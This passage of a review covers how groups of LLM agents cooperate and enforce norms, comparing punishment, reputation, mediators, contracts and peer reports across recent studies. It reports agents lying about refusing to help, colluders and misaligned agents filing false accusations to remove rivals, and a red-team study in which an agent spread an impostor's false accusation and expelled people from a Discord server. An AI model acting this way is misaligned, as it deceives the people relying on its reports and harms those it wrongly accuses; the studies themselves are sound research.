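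The prompts also differ in the goal they set. Zhu and colleagues told agents to maximize their own payoffs, so a chat model that helped at a loss was not following its instructions. Li and Shirado set no goal, so their games measure what a model does by default. Neither team told a model to enforce a rule. A model that closely pursues an assigned goal might enforce a rule well, even if it refuses to punish when told to act selfishly.

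### Why reasoning models can still punish more than people do

Liu and colleagues found that o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 punished unfair splits more often than people did. This doesn't necessarily contradict Li and Shirado, who compared reasoning models with chat models and had no human participants. A reasoning model can punish less than a chat model from the same family and still punish more than people do.

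Lei and colleagues tested reasoning and non-reasoning models from two of the same families, DeepSeek and Qwen, on unfair splits. As in Li and Shirado's third-party game, the reasoning model punished slightly more than the non-reasoning one in DeepSeek and much less in Qwen. The Qwen models differ in size between the studies, and the DeepSeek versions may differ too, but the pattern suggests that the model family matters at least as much as whether the model reasons.

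### How much models differ

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including prisoner's dilemmas, public-goods games and a commons game. The average cooperation rate in these ten ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

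Thinking made little difference to cooperation in the three pairs that Affonso compared. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 percent of the time without thinking and 39.3 percent with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 28.5 to 26.5 percent, and DeepSeek rose from 31.0 percent for V3 to 36.6 percent for R1. The agents played repeated games and could see what their partners had done, which may explain why Affonso did not find the large drops in cooperation that Li and Shirado found in one-round games.

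The prompt always stated the number of rounds, usually ten. The next table shows how often six of the models cooperated near the end and in response to a partner's previous move.

| Model | All rounds (%) | Round 9 (%) | Round 10 (%) | After partner cooperated (%) | After partner defected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 60.9 | 32.2 | 88.7 | 8.8 |
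| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 54.1 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 30.4 | 0.0 | 62.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

People typically cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the last round of such games. Teo says the models in Affonso's study collapsed into defection at the end, but Claude Opus 4.6 did not. GPT-4.1 did, and it is a chat model, so a sharp drop in the last round is not a reliable sign of a reasoning model. Such a drop does give builders reason to suspect that a model's good record in earlier rounds may not predict what it does once nobody can respond.

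The last two columns show how well a model distinguishes between partners. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always withheld cooperation after a defection and rarely did so after cooperation. GPT-5 Nano withheld it from everyone, which gives partners no reason to behave better. Llama 3.3 70B favored defectors, cooperating more often after a defection (22.2 percent) than after cooperation (14.3 percent).

Affonso suggests that forgiveness rates of 4 to 9 percent keep a single defection from causing permanent retaliation. That is optimistic for a ten-round game, because if two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 are both defecting and each has a 4.5 percent chance of cooperating in any round, it takes about 11 rounds on average before either cooperates.

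Affonso concludes that the developer is the best predictor of cooperation, but the models did not all face the same opponents. The nine most capable models played only against fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, with one trial per combination. The cheaper models also played one another. Opponents cooperated with Claude Opus 4.6 about 72 percent of the time and with Claude Haiku 4.5 about 50 percent of the time. If Haiku had faced the same mix of moves as Opus, the gap between their cooperation rates after the first round would have shrunk from about 32 percentage points to 17. However, the models' own behavior caused some of the difference in opponents' moves, since tit-for-tat cooperates more with a partner that cooperates.

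Upgrades can also change behavior considerably. Moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would lower cooperation from 50.3 to 6.3 percent. Defection would less than double, from 49.7 to 93.7 percent, although Affonso describes it as 33 times more frequent. The 33-fold change is the drop in cooperation from GPT-4o Mini to the smaller GPT-5 Nano. Cooperation rose, however, from 23.0 percent for GPT-5.3 to 48.4 percent for GPT-5.4. A builder should therefore repeat any test when the model version changes.

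The 38 games include third-party punishment, but Affonso's published tables don't give a punishment rate for each model. The newest models in the comparison are from early 2026. So a builder choosing an enforcer in late 2026 has to measure directly how willing a candidate model is to punish.

### A test that shows what kind of enforcer a model is

The test below uses the agents that share computing time. It has two parts, which run in separate conversations so that one decision doesn't influence the other. In the first, another agent asks the candidate for help. The candidate would give up 4 hours to help, and the help is worth 20 hours to the other agent. In the second, the candidate sees B take 30 hours from C and can give up some of its own hours to remove 30 from B.

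The builder varies three things:

- **The end.** In one version, this is the last round. In the other, another round follows with a 90 percent chance.
- **Gossip.** Either nobody else learns what the candidate did, or everyone does.
- **The price of punishing.** Removing the 30 hours costs the candidate either 6 hours or 30.

All prompts include the same rule: if the others learn that an agent refused a request or ignored a violation, they refuse that agent's next request. With gossip and an open end, a candidate that ignores B's act loses 0.9 × 20 = 18 hours on average. A candidate that cares only about its own hours should therefore punish when punishing takes 6 hours, but not when it takes 30. In the last round, or without gossip, it should never punish. It should help only when there is both gossip and an open end.

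The pattern of answers then shows the candidate's type.

| Type | Helps | Punishes | Suitable role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Only with gossip and an open end | Only with gossip, an open end and a price of 6 | Enforcer where others notice and reward enforcement |
| Committed | In every condition | In every condition at 6, less often at 30 | Enforcer that often acts unseen |
| Helper | In every condition | Rarely | Member of the group, but not its enforcer |
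| Punishing free-rider | Rarely | Often, even when it doesn't pay | Enforcer without access to the shared pool |
| Free-rider | Rarely | Rarely | Neither |

In Li and Shirado's games, DeepSeek-R1 free-rode but still punished other players. The games did not vary the ending, the audience or how much a player gave up to punish, so they cannot show whether o1 is strategic or simply punishes less often.

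The punishment part has eight conditions, and each needs a control in which B takes nothing, because a model that punishes an innocent agent is unsuitable however it answers the other cases. Adding the four helping conditions makes 20 cases, or 2,000 decisions at 100 runs each. The builder should give the options neutral labels and shuffle their order, as Affonso did. The prompts should not include an equilibrium hint like ALIGN's.

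A model could pass as strategic by recognizing phrases such as "last round" without weighing the payoffs. To check this, the builder can lower the chance of another round from 90 to 20 percent. Ignoring B then means losing only 4 hours on average, so a strategic candidate should stop punishing even when punishing uses up only 6. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of people playing against GPT-5.2, cites earlier work in which GPT-4 did not respond to changes in the chance of another round.

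The builder should then repeat the punishment part with the system prompt that the enforcer will use, including a sentence that says enforcement is its job. If a strategic candidate now punishes in every condition at a price of 6, the instruction may be enough to make it dependable. If it still stops when nobody is watching, the builder needs to make the model's decisions visible or choose another model. Running the test with thinking on and off also shows whether thinking is worth the extra time.

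An enforcer must also stop punishing an offender who has made amends. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), an agent retaliated after the experimenters made its opponent defect, then cooperated again after an apology. A builder can add one round in which B returns the hours and another in which B only apologizes, and check whether the candidate responds differently in each.

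For large groups, calling a model for every decision may be too expensive. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had models write a strategy in plain language and then turn it into a program. They ran the programs in groups of up to 256 agents and checked each one against all 5,461 possible histories of a short four-player game. Their games had no punishment, but a builder could add it as another action and read the candidate model's strategy before deployment. The program may behave differently from the model deciding case by case, so the builder should compare the two on a sample of cases.

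The last step is to test the candidate in the group it will join, with the same mix of models and for as long as the real task will last. A candidate that punishes reliably when tested alone may stop when other agents leave the punishing to it, and this shows up only when they play together.

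## Deciding whether peers should punish at all

A group may not need any of its members to act as an enforcer. Software can hold what each agent hands over in an exchange until both have delivered, or a contract can fix in advance what a violator owes. Agents can still judge one another under these arrangements, but cooperation no longer depends on one of them sacrificing some of its own payoff to punish another.

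### Four mechanisms in four dilemmas

*CoopEval*, which its researchers presented at ICML in 2026, compares two such arrangements with reputation and with repeated play between the same partners. It uses four games:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. A lone defector earns 3 and its partner gets nothing.
- In the public-goods game, three players each hold 1 point, and the game multiplies contributions by 1.5.
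- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both earn that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its price plus $2 and the other earns the lower price minus $2, so each wants to undercut the other until both charge $2.
- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to put in more money while its partner decides whether to share the returns. Both earn 10 if they trust and share, and 4 if they do neither. An investor whose partner keeps everything gets 0 and the partner gets 20.

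The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, each told to maximize its own points. Without any mechanism, all except GPT-4o defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first.

Under mediation, an agent can let a program choose its move, and everyone knows how the program will choose. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma the program cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, but defects for a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other earns 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by not delegating.

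A contract changes the payoffs instead. Suppose both players agree that anyone who cooperates collects 2 points from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel. If only one cooperates, the defector earns 3, pays 2 and keeps 1, while the cooperator ends up with 2. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other player does. The payment also compensates the victim, which costly punishment does not do.

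The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and chose one by vote. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the groups achieved, calculated from the published payoffs. Zero means everyone defects, and 100 means everyone cooperates.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
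| Reputation, detailed history | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 |
| Reputation, simple history | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 |
| Mediation | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 |
| Contracts | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 |

Reputation failed because most agents had a bad record almost at once, and agents that refused to cooperate with them got one too, as under image scoring. In the public-goods game and the traveler's dilemma, every model except the two Gemini versions free-rode or undercut in at least half of its first rounds. Leniency was not the cause, since agents defected against 80 to 100 percent of partners who had defected in the previous round.

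The researchers prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. Their main proof for reputation relies on a standing rule, under which a justified defection does not harm the defector's reputation. The agents in the experiment saw only the results of the last three rounds, without this rule or any verdicts. The low scores are therefore stronger evidence against giving agents raw histories than against gossip that uses defined verdicts.

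Contracts also carry a risk, because an agent that honors whatever it signs can lose points to a one-sided deal. In the public-goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have kept if everyone had free-ridden, while Qwen averaged 1.78. The standard error for Claude is 0.62, so a few bad deals could explain its low average, but a builder should still cap the payments.

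### A market with eight sets of rules

*CoopEval* did not include costly punishment, but Ng and Shen (2026) compared it with mediation and six other conditions in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*. Their market has 18 traders running on DeepSeek-V3, each told to care only about its own utility. A trader can make one of three goods. It loses 1 point for each unit it makes and earns 3 points for each unit it consumes of the other two goods. Each trader can trade only with its seven to nine neighbors. When a neighbor offers a swap, the trader can accept, reject, or take the goods and deliver nothing.

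The market ran for 200 rounds. Four programmed cheats joined after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150. All traders could talk privately or in public, and remembered how past partners had behaved. The table shows the average honest trader's total points.

| Condition | How it works | Rounds 1–50, no cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
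| Mediation | A program completes a trade if both sides delegate it | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Link-cutting | Traders drop partners and request new ones, as in RepuNet | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator | A program warns, fines and suspends repeat offenders | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Talk only | No further rules | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | A trader that breaks a contract pays the victim 6 points | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
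| Reputation score | Everyone sees each trader's record as a number | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints | Traders pay 1 point to accuse another | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | Traders pay 1 point to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Ng and Shen ran each condition once. A later mediated run, with hostile agents that sent misleading messages, reached 1,773 points, 14 percent more than the first. The 12 percent lead of link-cutting over talk alone could therefore be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain why sanctions left traders 43 percent worse off.

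Mediation succeeded because the mediator is free to use and neither side can cheat when both delegate. Traders delegated 58 percent of their trades, and nobody cheated in the rest. Ng and Shen also treat the rise from 359 to 407 points as a recovery under attack. But there was no 200-round run without cheats for comparison, so the traders may have become better at finding partners.

The reputation score reacted slowly. After each trade it kept 90 percent of its old value and added 0.1 if the trader had delivered. Newcomers started at the maximum of 1.0, so a cheat still scored 0.9 after its first theft and fell below 0.5 only after seven thefts in a row. Traders who relied on the score could have trusted a cheat for longer than if they had relied on their own memory.

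### Why did sanctions make the market poorer?

Ng and Shen attribute the result to second-order free-riding, citing Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues.

However, unused sanctions don't reduce anyone's earnings, so if traders had merely left the punishing to others, they should have earned about as much as with talk alone. Instead, they earned 189 points each in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats arrived, compared with 318 with talk alone. Free-riding can explain why sanctions brought no benefit, but not why each trader earned 129 points less.

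Too much punishment could have caused the loss. Each point spent on a sanction removes four points from the market, so the 18 traders could have caused the whole loss by spending about 580 points over 50 rounds. That is about two thirds of a point per trader per round, a modest amount for an agent that earns more than six points a round. Traders could also see that a sanction had occurred, but the target couldn't see who had imposed it, so a punished trader could have retaliated against the wrong agent.

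Traders may also have traded less because they feared sanctions or because they spent their turns on disputes. Ng and Shen report neither the number of sanctions nor the points spent on them, so readers can't tell these explanations apart. A log of sanctions and completed trades would make that possible.

The gap between sanctions and talk alone hardly changed as cheats arrived. It was 129 points in the first 50 rounds, then 135, 137 and 123. This steady gap doesn't fit Ng and Shen's view that sanctions do more damage as the number of adversaries grows. It also differs from the result of the human experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, in which the community with sanctions started out poorer but later overtook the one without them.

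Their explanation for the complaint system has the same weakness. They write that fees and fines deterred traders from filing complaints, but if nobody used the system, earnings should also be 318, not 206. A complaint costs the market 3 points whether it succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, the accuser pays 1, the offender pays 5 and the victim receives 3. If it fails, the accuser pays 1 plus a fine of 2. About 670 complaints in 50 rounds would account for the loss.

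The regulator also punished traders, with fines of 2 to 6 points, but it acted only on patterns such as cheating in more than 40 percent of recent trades, and no trader had to pay to have another fined. Before the cheats arrived, the regulated market earned exactly as much as the market with talk alone. By the end, it earned 36 points more per 50 rounds. Its gains were also the most evenly distributed of all eight conditions. In this market, the loss seems to come from letting traders decide when to punish, rather than from the penalties themselves.

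Ng and Shen blame the contract result on the extra steps, since traders completed only 2,717 trades under contracts, compared with 12,563 with talk alone. But with contracts, traders still earned 93 percent as much as with talk alone. Their trades must have been larger or better matched, so the number of trades is a poor guide to how well a market works.

### Managers who punish in public

In the manager experiments by Seyedin and colleagues, workers saw only the group's total contribution, while the manager saw each worker's contribution. The researchers also varied who learned about a punishment and measured how often agents contributed much less or more than they had announced.

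When everyone saw each punishment and the reason for it, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 3 broke none of their promises. When the target saw only that it had lost tokens and the others saw nothing, the three models broke 2.0, 2.4 and 4.3 percent of their promises, respectively. Qwen Plus broke about 21 percent in both versions.

Publicity therefore coincided with more honesty in three models and made no difference to a fourth. The differences are small, though. Five runs of 20 rounds with five agents produce at most 500 public messages, so 2 percent is about ten broken promises, which could all come from one run. Seyedin and colleagues did not report whether publicity changed the contributions.

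A manager may also get workers to cooperate without punishing or rewarding them. In six tests, a manager running on one model led four workers running on another. The published averages show no punishments or rewards in any test, yet agents contributed something in 91 to 100 percent of decisions. Qwen agents cooperated in 91 to 95 percent of decisions under Claude, Grok or GPT-4o managers, but in only 56 to 76 percent under Qwen managers. Agents in all these groups could talk, so the improvement may come from what the managers said or from the threat of a penalty.

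The researchers also removed the manager from groups that mixed five models. Cooperation fell by half a percentage point in the one mix without Qwen, and by 9 to 19.5 points in the five that included it. Four Claude agents kept a single Qwen agent cooperating, and from this Seyedin and colleagues conclude that peers can contain one free-rider but not two. But Qwen was also the only habitual free-rider in the mix without Grok, where cooperation fell by 13.5 points. Whether peers are enough seems to depend on the other members as well as the number of free-riders.

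### Peers report, and the system removes

A builder can also have agents report violations and let the system impose the penalty. Agents then give up little by reporting, so they have less reason to leave it to others. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this with simulated advertisers on social media, competing chatbots and fishing fleets on a shared lake. Each group had written norms, such as a ban on deceptive claims. Half the agents were compliant, and the researchers had made the other half misaligned, either by training them on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice, or by prompting them to win aggressively.

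In the simplest version, a single report permanently removed the accused agent. Agents trained on harmful material used this against their rivals. In the advertising and chatbot settings, they filed many false reports, and good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. In the lake setting, the same kind of agent reported mostly real violations.

Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to what the reporter gains. An advertiser benefits when any competitor disappears, honest or not. A fishing agent benefits most when the agent that disappears was overfishing. Peer reports are therefore more trustworthy when the accuser gains only from removing a real offender. But fishing agents with the aggressive prompt also filed false reports, and most of the fleet was gone within three rounds.

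The formal part of the study models how much weight to give a reporter. It does not model when a penalty deters. A reporter with v valid and f false reports has the reliability

(2 + v) / (3 + v + penalty)

which starts at two thirds. When agents report someone, the system adds up their reliabilities and asks a small language model to check the case once the sum reaches two thirds. In the plain version the penalty equals f. In the escalating version it is 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f), so each false report counts for more than the last. The table shows how many valid reports a reporter needs to return to its starting reliability.

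| False reports | Plain version | Escalating version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 18 |
| 5 | 10 | 90 |

Under the plain version, an agent can make one false report for every two valid ones indefinitely and still trigger checks. The escalating version prevents this, but over a long period it also silences honest agents. A reporter that is wrong 5 percent of the time falls below its starting reliability by its 120th report and keeps falling. The experiments lasted 15 rounds, too few for this to matter much, but a permanent system should let old mistakes expire.

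Ye and Steinhardt scored each version by how well it removed violators while sparing compliant agents. A score of 1 is no better than random removal. Across 12 combinations of setting and adversary, immediate removal scored between 0.74 and 3.14, and the escalating version scored between 1.77 and 4.47. The escalating version ranked first or second in 11 of the 12. A stricter version that removed anyone whose report failed the check did best against agents told to abuse the system, but it scored only 0.72 in one setting, where it also removed good agents for honest mistakes.

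These scores describe who was removed, and don't show that the remaining agents broke fewer norms because they feared removal. The study is evidence that enforcement can change who is in the group, but it doesn't show how much enforcement changes any one agent's behavior.

### What peer enforcement does not need

Mediators, contracts, managers and regulators all depend on a trusted system or authority. A mediator has to be able to carry out both sides of a trade. It can release both sides' files or computing time at the same moment, but it can't guarantee that advice is sound or that a repair will happen next week. A contract needs someone to confirm that it was broken and collect the payment. A manager or regulator needs authority that all members accept, and agents from rival firms may not agree on whose software should have it. If the manager or regulator makes a mistake, or an attacker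 takes it over, the whole group suffers.

An agent needs only a memory and a choice of partners to refuse to deal with a cheat. Repetition works in the same way and did well in *CoopEval*. When the researchers simulated a population in which higher-earning models became more common, cooperation under repetition rose to 99 percent of the maximum, about the same as under mediation and contracts. They could not run this simulation for reputation.

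Costly punishment requires a way to impose a loss on the target. In the marketplace and the public-goods games, the experimenters' software deducted the target's points. Outside a simulation, somebody has to give the agent that power, such as the right to cut another agent's allowance. A builder who can grant this right can often attach conditions to it, such as a check of the record before the loss takes effect.

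### Conditions that favor each arrangement

The five agents that share computing time may do best with a scheduler that runs an agent's jobs only after its weekly contribution has arrived. An agent that hasn't contributed then can't use the shared time, so the others don't need to punish it for free-riding. The affected agents may still need to judge other problems, such as a job that slows down everyone else's.

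| Arrangement | Conditions that favor it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Software controls everything the agents exchange | Agents fail to delegate, or the mediator is faulty |
| Contract | Software can measure the result and move payments, but can't do the work itself | One-sided terms |
| Repeated dealings | Agents can keep the same partners, with no known last round | Little protection from newcomers |
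| Reputation and refusal | Partners change often, and all agents share a rule of judgment and an accurate record | Chains of refusals |
| Manager or regulator | Agents share a pool, so refusing to contribute would hurt everyone, and all accept one authority | Favoritism, or rules that no longer fit the payoffs |
| Peer reports with central penalties | Only peers see the violations, and a verifier can check them | False reports by competitors |
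| Costly peer punishment | No common authority is available, agents can impose a real loss, and tests show that it falls on violators | Retaliation and losses greater than the harm prevented |

A builder can combine several of these. For example, a regulator's rules can become outdated, as Niranjani and colleagues found when their fixed rules kept forcing contributions after the pool had begun to lose tokens. If members could report that a rule now harms them, the builder would have a reason to suspend it, and no member would have to punish another.

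## False accusations and ignored corrections

Gossip, reputations and peer reports depend on what agents tell one another. They fail when a group believes a false accusation or ignores a fair criticism. Researchers have studied false accusations mainly in games and in one laboratory deployment. The evidence on ignored criticism comes from a public forum for agents and from a large set of programming experiments published in November 2026.

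### Liars in the donation game

Zhu and colleagues also tested their gossip system, ALIGN, against agents built to exploit it. In the simplest test, one agent always refused to help and never wrote a message. The other agents still reported it when it refused them, and they helped it less and less as these reports accumulated.

A harder test added two colluders that always refused to help, praised each other and published false criticism of the other agents. With most models, the honest agents still earned more on average than the colluders. They compared reports, discounted the false criticism and helped the colluders less. But they may have earned less than they would have without the colluders.

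The matching rules also made the test easier than it sounds. No pair meets twice, so the colluders can vouch for each other only once, unless they can post outside their own encounters. If the game had nine agents, like the main test, each honest agent would on average give three times to honest recipients and once to a colluder. An honest agent that always helped would then receive three true favorable reports and one false accusation. A colluder would receive about seven true accusations for every false favorable report. Readers who just counted reports would judge almost everyone correctly by the end of the game.

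With four colluders among the nine, an honest agent's reports would split two against two, so counting them would no longer work. A builder should therefore test the system with more and more colluders until it fails, instead of stopping at two.

Agents also made false reports when there was no attacker. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for cooperating when he had just refused. In another, Qwen3-235B-Instruct received help, announced that the donor had refused, and advised everyone to withhold help from him until he showed he would reciprocate. Neither agent had an obvious reason to lie, so these may have been mistakes. A mistaken accusation harms the donor as much as a deliberate one, and a system that looks only for malicious accusers will miss it.

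### When donors could report on themselves

An agent that knows an accusation is false can warn the others only if it has a way to respond. Zhu and colleagues tested a similar situation by letting donors publish their own account of what they had done alongside the recipient's report. Donors could lie in their accounts. The table gives percentages of rounds.

| Model | Helped, recipient reports only | Helped, donor reports too | Donor's report was true |
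|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 98 | 94 | 97 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99 | 92 | 91 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94 | 73 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60 | 71 | 90 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73 | 22 | 49 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94 | 15 | 15 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69 | 0 | 36 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that ALIGN still promotes cooperation for most models. Five of the eight kept helping in most rounds, but the average helping rate fell from 86 to 58 percent. LLaMA helped in 15 percent of rounds and reported truthfully in 15 percent, as expected if it always claimed to have helped.

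One Qwen agent explained its reasons for refusing and then lying about it. It expected the recipient to report the refusal truthfully, but reasoned that later readers would be unsure which of the two conflicting reports to believe. A false denial can therefore help a free-rider even if nobody fully believes it.

The models that lied most ended up with fewer points, and Zhu and colleagues call their strategy short-sighted. LLaMA's average discounted return fell from 14.5 to 2.2 points. But all agents in a group ran on the same model, so each liar was grouped with other agents that refused to help. A single liar in a helpful group might have benefited from lying.

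A builder should still let the accused reply, because otherwise a false accusation goes unchallenged. The builder should require the reply to cite evidence that others can check, such as a log entry or a crash report. The builder can test whether replies work by comparing how often they clear innocent and guilty agents. If replies clear 60 of 100 falsely accused agents and 10 of 100 guilty ones, they help the group tell the two apart, but if they clear 60 of each, they only weaken every accusation.

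### Claims about motives

Evidence can establish what an agent did more easily than why it did it. In Ng and Shen's marketplace, traders could check claims about past trades against a public ledger. They largely dismissed hostile agents' generic falsehoods, so these did little damage. The most damaging attack made claims about the motives behind real trades. The ledger showed that those trades had happened but could not confirm or refute the alleged motives.

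Under this attack, honest traders earned 1,350 points over the whole game, 13.3 percent less than the 1,556 they earned against simple programmed cheats. Trades between honest agents fell by 28.5 percent in the first 50 rounds after the hostile agents arrived.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the claims, because the same attackers made many trade offers in bad faith. Ng and Shen also ran each version only once, so chance could account for a drop of this size. It's plausible that uncheckable claims do more harm, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

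Claims about acts are easy to separate from claims about motives. Among the agents that share computing time, "B delivered 3 hours on Tuesday instead of 10" is about an act and can be checked against the scheduler's log. "B is saving its best hours for D" is about a motive, so the software that updates reputations should ignore it until someone restates it as a claim about acts, such as how many hours B gave to D and to everyone else.

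### An accusation on an impostor's word

False accusations can also come from people. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own email accounts, lasting memory and access to the chat service Discord. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

In a follow-up test, a researcher posed as the owner of an agent called Ash, which ran on the model Kimi K2.5. She falsely told Ash that a named person was planning to harm the owner and others, and asked it to spread the warning as widely as possible. Ash emailed everyone on its contact list and some others, and within minutes several recipients wrote to ask about the message. Ash also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a forum for agents, but failed because of an unrelated account suspension.

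An accusation can also lead directly to a penalty. In an earlier test, a researcher who did not own Ash persuaded it to follow a shared rulebook that he could still edit. He then added a list of banned members and their alleged offenses. When he asked Ash to enforce the bans, it removed people from the Discord server, including members of the research team.

Two other agents, Doug and Mira, both running on Claude Opus 4.6, did better against a similar trick. A researcher emailed them, posing as their owner, and claimed that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the Discord account that the email said was compromised. Each also treated the other's agreement as confirmation, although both relied on that account. If the email had been genuine, the same reasoning would have led them to trust the impostor.

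These are single cases on different models, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. They suggest that an agent should confirm who sent an accusation, through a channel the sender does not control, before repeating it or acting on it. The agent should also record where each supporting report came from, so that two agents repeating one source count as one report.

### Criticism on Moltbook

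On Moltbook, a discussion site modeled on Reddit, registered agents post, comment and vote. The site drew many researchers when it opened in January 2026 because agents could criticize one another without an experimenter telling them to.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, analyzed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents. They classified a post as an instruction if it contained any term from a list that includes "use", "run", "should" and "how to", and 18.4 percent of posts did. They also sorted comments by keyword, counting phrases such as "good idea" as endorsement and "unsafe" or "against rules" as norm enforcement. Posts with instructions drew a larger share of norm-enforcing comments and a slightly smaller share of endorsements than other posts. Insults were rare, and most comments fit none of the categories.

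Keywords are a crude guide to what these agents were doing. "You should never run unknown code" counts as a risky instruction, and "Right, that would be unsafe" counts as enforcement, although the second agent agrees with the first. Posts about security probably contain more of both kinds of words, which could produce the pattern without any agent correcting another. At least 85 percent of the posts in the sample had no comments. Manik and Wang did not measure whether anyone followed the instructions or whether the agents that posted them withdrew them.

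*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports clearer objections in a data set of 148,000 agents. On February 9, posts from a token-trading scheme made up 96 percent of all posts. In communities devoted to other subjects, the researchers found 886 posts that discussed the scheme, and a language model classified 305 of them as complaints. Some came from communities that the scheme had not reached. But agents rarely discussed the matter at length, since replies to replies made up only 0.5 percent of the conversation. The researchers did not test whether the complaints reduced the spam.

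### Few authors came back

*Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares what happened after a criticism in five Moltbook communities and five Reddit communities on similar subjects, such as philosophy and computer building. The Moltbook data cover January 28 to February 17, 2026. The Reddit comments date from 2018 to 2021, before language models could have written many of them.

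The researchers searched replies for phrases such as "source?" and "that's wrong", and counted each match as a challenge. They then checked whether the challenged author returned, how long the exchange lasted, and whether anyone clarified, apologized or supplied evidence. They counted phrases such as "I meant" and "you're right" as repairs. Because keywords can mislead, two language models and a human annotator also judged whether a real repair had taken place. The last row of the table uses GPT-5.4's verdicts.

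| | Reddit (%) | Moltbook (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that answer another comment | 66.3 | 6.4 |
| Challenges that drew a reply from anyone | 58.8 | 1.8 |
| Challenges after which the challenged author returned | 40.9 | 1.2 |
| Challenges that led to an exchange of several turns | 38.5 | 0.09 |
| Challenges after which the author returned and made a real repair | 34.4 | 0.4 |

The last Moltbook figure is four cases out of 1,005. The gap remained when Zhang and colleagues used only data from each Reddit community's first six months, so Moltbook being newer does not explain it.

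The search for challenges was much less accurate on Moltbook, where only 22 percent of the matches were real challenges, compared with 66 percent on Reddit. Even if every returning author had answered a real challenge, the return rates would be about 5.5 percent on Moltbook and 62 percent on Reddit. The study also counted only challenges to comments, not to posts, although most Moltbook comments reply to a post.

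### Did the agents see the criticism?

Zhang and colleagues then challenged four models, varying whether the model could see the text of the challenge, whether it received a notification, and whether it had more than one turn. Across 48,000 responses, seeing the text raised the share with repair phrases in all four models, by 7 to 42 percentage points. Notifications had a smaller effect, which differed between models.

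GPT-5.4 used repair phrases in 40.9 percent of responses when shown the challenge and in 7.8 percent when shown no comment. An uncritical comment of the same length on a related topic produced a rate of 7.3 percent, so the effect came from the criticism itself.

Unsurprisingly, a model responds better to criticism it can read. This matters because many agents on Moltbook may never have received the replies to their comments. OpenClaw, the software that Shapira and colleagues used for their agents, normally wakes an agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist. In their laboratory, these scheduled tasks often failed to run, and agents seldom acted unless a person prompted them. An agent with the same setup could post on Moltbook and never look at the thread again.

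The fix is to put the full text of a criticism into the accused agent's next prompt and require an answer. An answer doesn't guarantee a correction, because an agent can write "you're right" and do the same thing an hour later. The probe measured only what agents wrote.

### Who wrote the posts?

Some of Moltbook's content may have come from people. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), anyone with an API key, the code that lets a program use the site, could post under a registered agent's name. The paper cites an analysis of the platform's first three days that called authorship "fundamentally ambiguous". Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, found that several widely shared screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist.

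Manik and Wang assumed that agents wrote everything in their data. If people wrote some of the warnings, agents enforced norms less often than they counted. Human involvement explains the low return rate less well, since people on Reddit often come back, but someone advertising through an agent's account may have no interest in a discussion. Moltbook is therefore better evidence about one platform in its first weeks than about agents in general.

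### Rejected cheats that others copied

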